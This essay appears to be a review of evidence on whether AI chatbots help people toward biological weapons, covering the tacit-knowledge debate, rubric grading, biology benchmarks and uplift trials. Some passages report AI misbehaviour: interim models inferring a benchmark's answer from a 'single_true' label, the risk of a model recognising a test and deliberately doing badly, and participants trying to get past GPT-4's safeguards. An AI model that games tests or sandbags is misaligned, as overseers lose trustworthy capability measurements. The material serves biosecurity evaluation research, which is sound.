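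Her most telling evidence comes from Soviet scientists who sent instructions to other Soviet scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which applies her argument to AI, describes two weapons that a Russian institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help. One of the two took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in the local staff's knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the site, its people and its environment took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

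On the six dimensions, the document these staff had was correct, as complete as its authors could make it, and written by people who had made the thing themselves. The staff lacked fit and help with failures. A chatbot's answer to a stranger would normally be much worse than that document.

Experts in neighbouring fields also needed years. In the podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that leading virologists at a new Soviet facility spent about five years learning weapons work while weapons scientists from another facility trained them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents.

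Kathleen Vogel, who worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on some of this research, found a similar gap in open science when she interviewed the university researchers who made a virus from synthetic DNA in a 2002 experiment. Jefferson and colleagues report her finding that a crucial step depended on craft skills specific to that laboratory, and that the published protocols did not show this. According to Angeli Patel's write-up of a talk on Vogel's 2013 book, Vogel thinks that analysts attend to knowledge in documents and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. Her earlier paper *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) acknowledged that tacit knowledge is difficult to assess in practice, because it may fade when people stop using it and governments had no good way to measure how much a former weapons scientist still had.

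Both scholars infer that access to instructions is a poor guide to whether a state or a small group can make a weapon. In an article with the same main title as her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that such intangible factors held back South Africa's programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, just as they had the larger programmes. Secrecy made matters worse because people hiding their work can't share knowledge freely.

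The inference has two serious problems. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired the book, raised the first when he and several other scholars reviewed it in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). He objected that the book never properly defined success. Armies want weapons with precise and predictable effects that spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need any of that, so a long history of disappointing military results may make the task look harder than it is for them. Hymans pointed to a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

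Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that her footnote defined an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that the accident involved an agent still in development. This answers the complaint about the definition but not the underlying worry that an agent her definition excludes might still have killed many people. The definition also excludes the Oregon attack of 1984, which made hundreds of people ill. Anyone who claims that tacit knowledge prevents attacks has to specify how large an attack they mean.

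The second problem is that the programmes had many other faults. Political interference, fear, secrecy, shortages and rival departments all slowed the Soviet scientists down. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how the Soviet programme ever produced anything useful, and thought this made it a poor test of what newer technology could do. Her theory is about organisation as much as skill, and the cases can't show how long a well-run small team would have needed. The transfer of protocols between Soviet sites is better evidence than the overall record, because people with the document failed, then succeeded once its authors joined them.

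### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that much of this is irrelevant to the kind of attack people fear from novices. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among the post's contributors. They object that writers use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette (a tool for measuring small amounts of liquid), which is easy to learn, to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before, which is not. In their view, using one term for all these skills makes the whole set look as hard to learn as the hardest of them. They instead arrange the skills along a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement.

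| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids with a pipette | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with known remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

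They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They say training material for these skills is plentiful and many of the procedures work despite mistakes. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

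The spectrum improves on arguments about whether tacit knowledge matters. Harry Collins has argued, as Marris and colleagues mention, that people need some tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual. Plenty of people use bread machines, so showing that a task involves tacit knowledge doesn't show that it is hard.

The two sides also disagree about the facts less than their titles suggest. In 2014 Jefferson and colleagues presented pipetting as a notable challenge, quoting amateur biologists in Manchester who said that learning to use a pipette properly had taken them weeks. Jia and colleagues also say it takes weeks for a person without supervision, but they present this as a low barrier. Whether a few weeks is a long time depends on how patient a would-be attacker is.

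Both sides cite iGEM too. SecureBio cites it as evidence that young people can learn quickly. Jefferson and colleagues noted that the teams get considerable guidance from senior academics and that students with biological training tend to do the laboratory work. One student hoped to gain laboratory experience alongside his modelling but gave up within weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. The degree figures are limited in a similar way because most graduates had teachers, equipment and years to practise. The figures show that many people already have basic skills, which is worrying in itself, but not that a beginner could easily acquire them alone. Olvera's central argument in *Tacit Knowledge* is that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on teaching from mentors, not from reading.

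The main disagreement is over the lower rows of the table. SecureBio itself estimates that learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and the Soviet facilities lost their time at roughly this stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is largely right about novices if a harmful outcome requires that skill, while SecureBio is right if it requires only the skills in the upper rows. Jia and colleagues state that the simplest route needs only foundational skills, but they could hardly prove this in public without describing the route. Readers have to trust the claim or look for evidence from harmless stand-in tasks. Readers also need to know which part of an attack each side means. SecureBio is discussing laboratory procedures for producing pathogens, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley insists that an agent is not yet a weapon and that every later stage requires different skills.

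In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments relying on the tacit-knowledge argument may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it is less convincing about biology because organisms, unlike chemicals, have to be kept alive. A study of Aum Shinrikyo cited by Marris and colleagues suggested that biological weapons seem to require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, which a chemist might be able to make from documents.

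Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without chatbots. In one task, participants first had to choose, on paper, the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. In the chatbot group, 56 people appeared to have requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them made the correct product. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so a lack of hand skill, which had seemed to explain the failures, could not account for all of them.

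The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Some of the failures that had looked like missing tacit knowledge came from bad instructions, which better models can fix. The 41% may overstate novices' skill, since the people who chose correctly could also have been the more careful workers. Even with a sound plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so the bench work was also an obstacle. The result is evidence against the strongest version of both positions, because some novices can succeed at practical work without a mentor, but correct instructions are not enough for most of them.

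This was one of many tasks an attack would involve. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), republished by the website Portside, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says it is an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge, which is mainly what AI helps with, and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

### How graders turn an answer into a score

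Researchers comparing hundreds of answers usually score them with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, with points for each. General impressions are unreliable because a fluent answer makes a good impression whether or not it would work. The researchers first decide on the task and the reader, and then specialists list what that reader would need. Ideally, two graders mark each answer separately, without knowing where it came from, and compare their marks. If they often disagree on an item, its wording is probably unclear.

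A grader can easily check whether a mayonnaise recipe includes egg yolk, but the order of steps is harder to score because only some steps are interchangeable. The cook can add the salt before or after the vinegar, but can't add all the oil before the yolk. A rubric therefore has to accept any order that works and reject those that don't. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem at RAND, in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, when they used software to grade a model's step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that the model could provide relevant instructions, but said that the rubric still had problems with the sequence of steps and clarity, and that the automated grader needed more rigorous testing.

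Adding up the points can also give a worse answer the higher score. Suppose a mayonnaise rubric has ten items worth one point each. One recipe gets nine of them right but tells the cook to add a tablespoon of salt, so it scores 90% even though the result is inedible. Another recipe works but scores 70% because it leaves out advice on storage, the choice of oil and what to serve with the mayonnaise. Graders can deal with this by giving zero to any answer that gets a critical item wrong. The total then depends heavily on which items the specialists consider critical, so a report of such scores should explain how they decided.

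A zero is right only for a reader who wouldn't notice the error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a procedure contains one critical mistake. A novice has a 5% chance of spotting and fixing it, and then a 20% chance of carrying out the corrected procedure, so the overall chance of success is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. For a trained biologist, the two figures are 80% and 50%, so the overall chance is 40%.

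Now suppose a newer model gives the same answer without the mistake. The novice's chance of success rises from 1% to 20%, and the biologist's from 40% to 50%. Fixing the mistake makes the novice 20 times as likely to succeed and the biologist only 1.25 times as likely. If real cases are anything like this, improvements in accuracy matter most for the people who are worst at checking answers. A finding that novices could not use chatbots' answers would also go out of date sooner than a similar finding about experts.

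The calculation leaves out the chance to try again. A cook can see mayonnaise separate, ask what went wrong and start over with another egg. A pupil who tests vinegar with alkali of the wrong strength gets a plausible figure for its acidity and no hint that it is wrong. A chatbot can help much more with the first kind of error than the second, because the user has to notice a problem before asking about it. Graders estimating how far a person would get therefore need to record how serious each error is, whether the person would notice it, and how soon.

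## What tests of biological knowledge measure

Marking answers with a rubric takes specialists a long time, and companies release new models every few months. Much of the public evidence about chatbots' knowledge of biology therefore comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that software can usually mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted the tests that companies had reported for their latest models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

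### How researchers build a benchmark

Test builders first decide what to measure. A SecureBio speaker said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the organisation tries to have each test measure one specific capability. Specialists then write the questions, other specialists check them, and a third group answers them to provide a human score for comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes how OpenAI made a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with relevant doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. If they had adapted a procedure from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not find the answer online. For each procedure, they made up three realistic mishaps and described the failed result. The model has to explain in writing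 what went wrong. Twelve other scientists with doctorates also answered the questions.

OpenAI compares its models with the 80th percentile of these experts, a score that about four in five of them did not beat. On TroubleshootingBench that score is only 36.4%, probably because the questions concern small details of other people's procedures. With just 12 experts, the two or three best determine this score, and one more strong scientist could have changed it. For another test, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. This usually sets a higher bar, because the group outvotes individual mistakes. Anyone who claims that a model is "better than experts" therefore needs to state which comparison they are using.

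Researchers keep many questions private, partly because models can memorise published ones. A developer that collects training text from the internet may include a benchmark's answers without noticing. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends holding some questions back and using canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked test easier to detect. Researchers also keep questions private for safety, because a question that closely matched a step in a real attack would be a better test of danger but might also teach readers something useful for an attack. However, outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good. SecureBio suggests showing the questions privately to independent auditors, but says this reduces the problem only a little.

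Tests with private questions can still contain clues to the answers. OpenAI retired a test in which models had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It hadn't told the models that exactly one would, but some interim model versions inferred this from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known benchmark of biological knowledge is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Virologists who had or were studying for doctorates wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. According to SecureBio, the questions cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model could supply the most dangerous information.

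Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, the model must select every true statement and no false ones. A harmless version might describe a jam that hasn't set and include the statements "The fruit contained too little pectin" and "The cook should have boiled the jam for less time." Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, and ten allow 1,024.

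SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists for comparison and scored them on questions in their own sub-areas. They averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet. The best model in June 2025, when Ho and Berg were writing, was OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8%.

The marking may make this gap look larger than it is. Suppose every question had five statements and mistakes were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions completely right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44% (0.74⁵ and 0.85⁵). A model with twice the experts' score could therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement.

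The New York Times wrote that ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists. This is a ranking, and a model can rank above nearly all the experts while getting most of the questions wrong, as o3 did. The group had 36 virologists, so 94% is 34 people. The group was not a random sample of the world's virologists, and SecureBio notes that the experts who take its tests often answer only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, the only person who beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions in their field of expertise.

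The experts were answering questions about a written scenario, whereas in their own laboratories they could have examined the sample again or run another experiment, so the ranking doesn't mean that ChatGPT could do a virologist's job. The result is still relevant to the baseline, because specialists with internet search did worse than a chatbot. It probably understates how useful search would be for ordinary laboratory questions, since the question writers deliberately chose ones that are hard to look up.

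Models have since outscored all the experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first that SecureBio found to do so, and GPT-5.5 was the second, scoring 52.0% in April 2026. No model can rank higher against the experts, although GPT-5.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong.

### Writing and repairing laboratory procedures

The UK government's AI Security Institute has private tests in which models write their answers instead of choosing from a list. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the models with scientists who have doctorates or similar experience. On more than 280 biology questions, the scientists scored 38% and the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the scientists scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher. Readers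 could mistake these relative differences for the models' scores.

The institute also had models write complete procedures for dual-use biology tasks. AI graders scored each procedure from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. Models first produced passing procedures in late 2024. The institute then checked a selection of them in a wet lab and found them feasible. This is much better evidence of completeness than a quiz score. It may apply less to novices if experts did the laboratory work, because they may have filled gaps in the procedures.

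Results from the United States are less consistent. LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can fix errors inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg reported that models had largely mastered LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions by mid-2025. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, and more than a year later its GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% on them. The 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 54%. A chatbot that can pick the right correction from a list may not come up with it without one, which is what a user with a failed experiment would need it to do.

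### Scores in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored above the expert baseline on two of the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge how much a model could help novices with laboratory work. It also scored above the baseline on a third test if refusals count as correct answers.

| Test | Experts' comparison score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
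| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten for short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it wants a cautious upper estimate, and a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This choice matters most for the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. Its score is 90% if those 16 count as correct, 86% (38 out of 44) if they are left out, and 63% if they count as wrong. The experts' score was 80%, so the model scores above them by the first two methods and below them by the third.

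SecureBio scores models only on the questions they answer, which can mislead in a different way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens and still scored higher than GPT-5.5, because its score came entirely from the few it answered, which may have been easier than the rest.

GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. But it did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the human pathogen questions (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly worse on a test of very rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct step change in biological capabilities.

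Scores for Claude need particular care because the public product may not use the named model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explained that Claude Fable 5 passed requests about virology and other dual-use subjects to another model, Opus 5. Anyone who ran a virology benchmark through the public version of Fable 5 would mostly have been testing Opus 5.

Several older tests no longer distinguish between the leading models. Ho and Berg plotted years of benchmark scores, many of them collected by Lenni Justen and by RAND researchers in studies from 2025. Models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them on most of the tests by mid-2025. LAB-Bench was largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for it to show much further progress. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions about hazardous knowledge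 reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz, was also largely saturated. Anthropic had called the VCT saturated too, because its model had passed the expert score, but Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake because the best model still got more than half the questions wrong.

OpenAI is now considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge test for the same reason. A test can stop being useful well before models reach 100%, because some of the questions they still miss may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

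A saturated benchmark may still contain some informative questions. To find them, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Two models with abilities of 3 and 4 would have chances of 95% and 98% on a question of difficulty 0, so the question does little to show which is better. On a question of difficulty 3.5, their chances would be 38% and 62%. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter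 more for real-world risk.

### Whether the tests measure the risk

Ho and Berg argued that a bad score is more informative than a good one. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work probably can't help much with it, but one that answers them well may still be of little help, because benchmarks leave out much of the real task. They thought the VCT was much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it focuses on practical knowledge, but they were still sceptical about inferring uplift from questions in this format.

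Many of the companies' other tests were hard to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company would have seen significant additional risk if a chatbot had multiplied that score by five. The result would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects the public but doubted that publishing this detail would be dangerous. They knew of no published results from four other developers, including xAI and DeepSeek.

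Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks more likely. The objections were that written tests don't measure physical skill and that they barely cover whether an attacker could get a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg thought both had some merit but that neither ruled out the danger. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards in 2025, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could exclude it.

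SecureBio, which made the VCT and so has an interest in defending such tests, has answered this kind of criticism without naming Epoch AI. It concedes, among other things, that the link between benchmark scores and potential harm "is poorly understood". Its main argument is that a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model, while a large uplift trial in a laboratory costs millions and may be out of date within months. It also argues that low scores can help rule out a danger if the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. That argument fails if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

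SecureBio proposes recording where chatbots helped or misled people in a laboratory trial, then writing benchmark questions about those points to test later models. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar with the chatbots' mistakes from the 2025 trial. This seems the most promising use of benchmarks, but it depends on new models failing in roughly the same places as old ones.

For now, benchmark scores mainly measure whether a chatbot's answers are correct. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can complete a long task, because a mistake on one question usually doesn't affect the next. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had models design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong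 order.

The scores are even weaker evidence about use by a real person. Whoever writes a benchmark question has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in the correct terms. A novice might just send a blurred photograph and ask why nothing has happened. The institute came closer to this situation by pairing images with questions phrased as a novice might ask them, though it still chose the images and wrote the questions itself. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first outperformed them in mid-2025.

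Newer tests are closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data, because tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. The AI system works alone in both tests, so neither measures uplift.

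## What changes when people plan with AI on paper

Unlike benchmarks, uplift trials include a person who has to decide what to ask and which replies to believe. In the cheaper trials, participants write an answer or plan that specialists grade, and nobody handles biological material.

### How researchers run a planning trial

Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and assign them at random to work with internet search alone or with search plus a chatbot. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Specialists then grade the answers without knowing which group each came from, because a grader who expected the chatbot to help might mark its users more generously.

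Some researchers instead have each person do some tasks with a chatbot and others without. This design needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, although the tasks have to differ.

The time limit can change the result. If a chatbot mainly saves search time, its users may be well ahead after an hour and no further ahead after a month. The choice of model also matters. A company can give participants a special version that doesn't refuse, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, or the public version, which shows what most people would get.

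### Two studies from 2024

RAND ran one of the earliest trials, using chatbots from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 main teams of three researchers who played attackers in four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

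The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without them averaged 3.52. Chance could easily explain this gap, since one at least that large would appear about 64% of the time even if chatbots made no difference. No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

Only four teams worked without a chatbot, which is a very small comparison group, and who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two extra teams that had a chatbot but little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last. The best of the 15 plans came from an extra team of chatbot specialists, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers. That plan was also not included in the graders' final discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

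One of the two chatbots refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The study therefore can't show whether that chatbot would have helped someone who got answers from it.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group got GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. Each question concerned a different agent, so that the answers would not form a plan for any one weapon.

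GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons, which increases the chance of finding an apparent effect by luck. The gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

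The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but they also had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

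The completeness scores are also doubtful because chatbots write long answers, while a person working from web pages may not write down everything they found. Length can also give graders a clue about which answers were written with a chatbot's help, which weakens the blinding.

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean only that the trial was too small. Suppose people's scores typically differ from their group's average by about two points. By the usual formula, a trial with two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is at least 1.6 points. Detecting a gain of 0.88 points as reliably would take about 80 people in each group, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI recognised this problem and added that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, whereas standard statistical methods mainly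 guard against false alarms.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were inconclusive and more useful as guides to further research. That was right at the time, and they are now too old to be good evidence about current chatbots.

### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices better models and much more time. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten of the 57 participants, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one long computing task, with or without chatbots.

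There were eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. The chatbot users could consult several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

They did better on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for people with internet search alone, and on a similar test about human pathogens they scored 41.3% against 10.4%. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with chatbots (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is wide, but all of it is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

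The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.05 to 0.20. Accuracy itself rose by 12 percentage points, to about 3.4 times its earlier level, and novices with chatbots were still wrong about five times in six.

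The only set on which chatbots didn't improve scores was a long virology task. People without chatbots scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where a chatbot would have helped. If they are right, the result fits the argument that chatbots help by finding and organising public information. But this is only one task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

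Chatbot users also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes for most comparable questions. The experts might have done better with the same time.

On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored the novices who used models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, it scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. A person who can't judge the answers may ask a poor question, choose the wrong reply from several, or reject a correct one. Assisted novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very difficult questions, but that result deserves less weight because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

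The novices were also poor judges of their own work. When chatbot users said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. Someone who feels certain of a plan is unlikely to check it for errors.

The study has other limits. Ten people produced the human results for six of the eight task sets. Every participant knew whether they had a chatbot, and the researchers could not completely rule out that people in the comparison group secretly used one. The team added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it and it made no significant difference.

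The paper's claim about safeguards is less well supported than its claim about accuracy. The abstract says 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, but that figure is the share of chatbot users in whose written comments an automated analysis found no sign of difficulty. The same analysis found mentions of chatbot refusals from 22% of people in the group without chatbots, which suggests it was not very reliable.

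### What the user already knows

A novice answering a benchmark question already knows what the problem is. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested whether a chatbot could lead biologists to a danger they had never heard of. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He ran the experiment before the publication of a report he had helped write on a newly recognised biological threat.

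Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a hypothetical organism. The ten who had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search averaged 28.5 out of 100, while the two who had only web search averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article scored 36 on the same scale, so the chatbot had not helped. It often made a mistaken claim early on, and the biologists tended to accept it.

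Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal anything, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored 5 even when he asked the questions.

From this, Esvelt proposed four stages. At stage 1, a model can't explain a new threat even to an expert who already knows about it. At stage 2 it can explain the threat to that expert, at stage 3 to an expert who doesn't know about it, and at stage 4 to an unskilled person. He placed Haiku at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2, and had no examples of stages 3 or 4.

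Several of the 2026 transcripts came from experts on biological threats, including Esvelt, so they may show only something like stage 2. They can still serve as a warning, since a later model may do the same for people who know less.

The experiment is much too small to establish the stages. The comparison group was only two people, the study covered one threat, and Sonnet graded the answers. Esvelt also acknowledges that he may have given the models hints without meaning to, and that a new model could skip a stage.

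### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run planning trials on several versions of Claude. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

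In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports two 2026 trials with doctoral-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. The biologists used a version of the model without its usual refusals, so the results describe the model's abilities, not what a member of the public would get.

In the protocol trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus, a task for which published methods already existed. The rubric had 96 points and included 18 critical items, and an error in any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

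| Who wrote the protocols | People or AI runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a comparison group with only the internet, though that group had just six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average number of critical failures had been below 1.8.

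Users of Opus 4.6, the newer model, made more critical errors than users of Opus 4.5, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was a worse assistant. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Each group also had only ten people, so two or three unusually good or bad participants could account for much of the difference.

In the scenario trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail instead of objecting. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so "uplifted" was the graders' opinion of how much the model contributed, not a measured difference between people with and without it.

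Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model. The median specialist thought it saved meaningful time, and nobody gave it the highest rating for uplift. Several concluded that it helped most where they knew least. One of them pointed out that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

### Why a much better plan can still fail

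As an invented example, suppose people with internet search average 35 out of 96 points on a rubric like Anthropic's, and people with a chatbot average 60. The chatbot users score about 1.7 times as high, or 26 percentage points higher. Every plan in both groups could still contain a critical mistake and fail.

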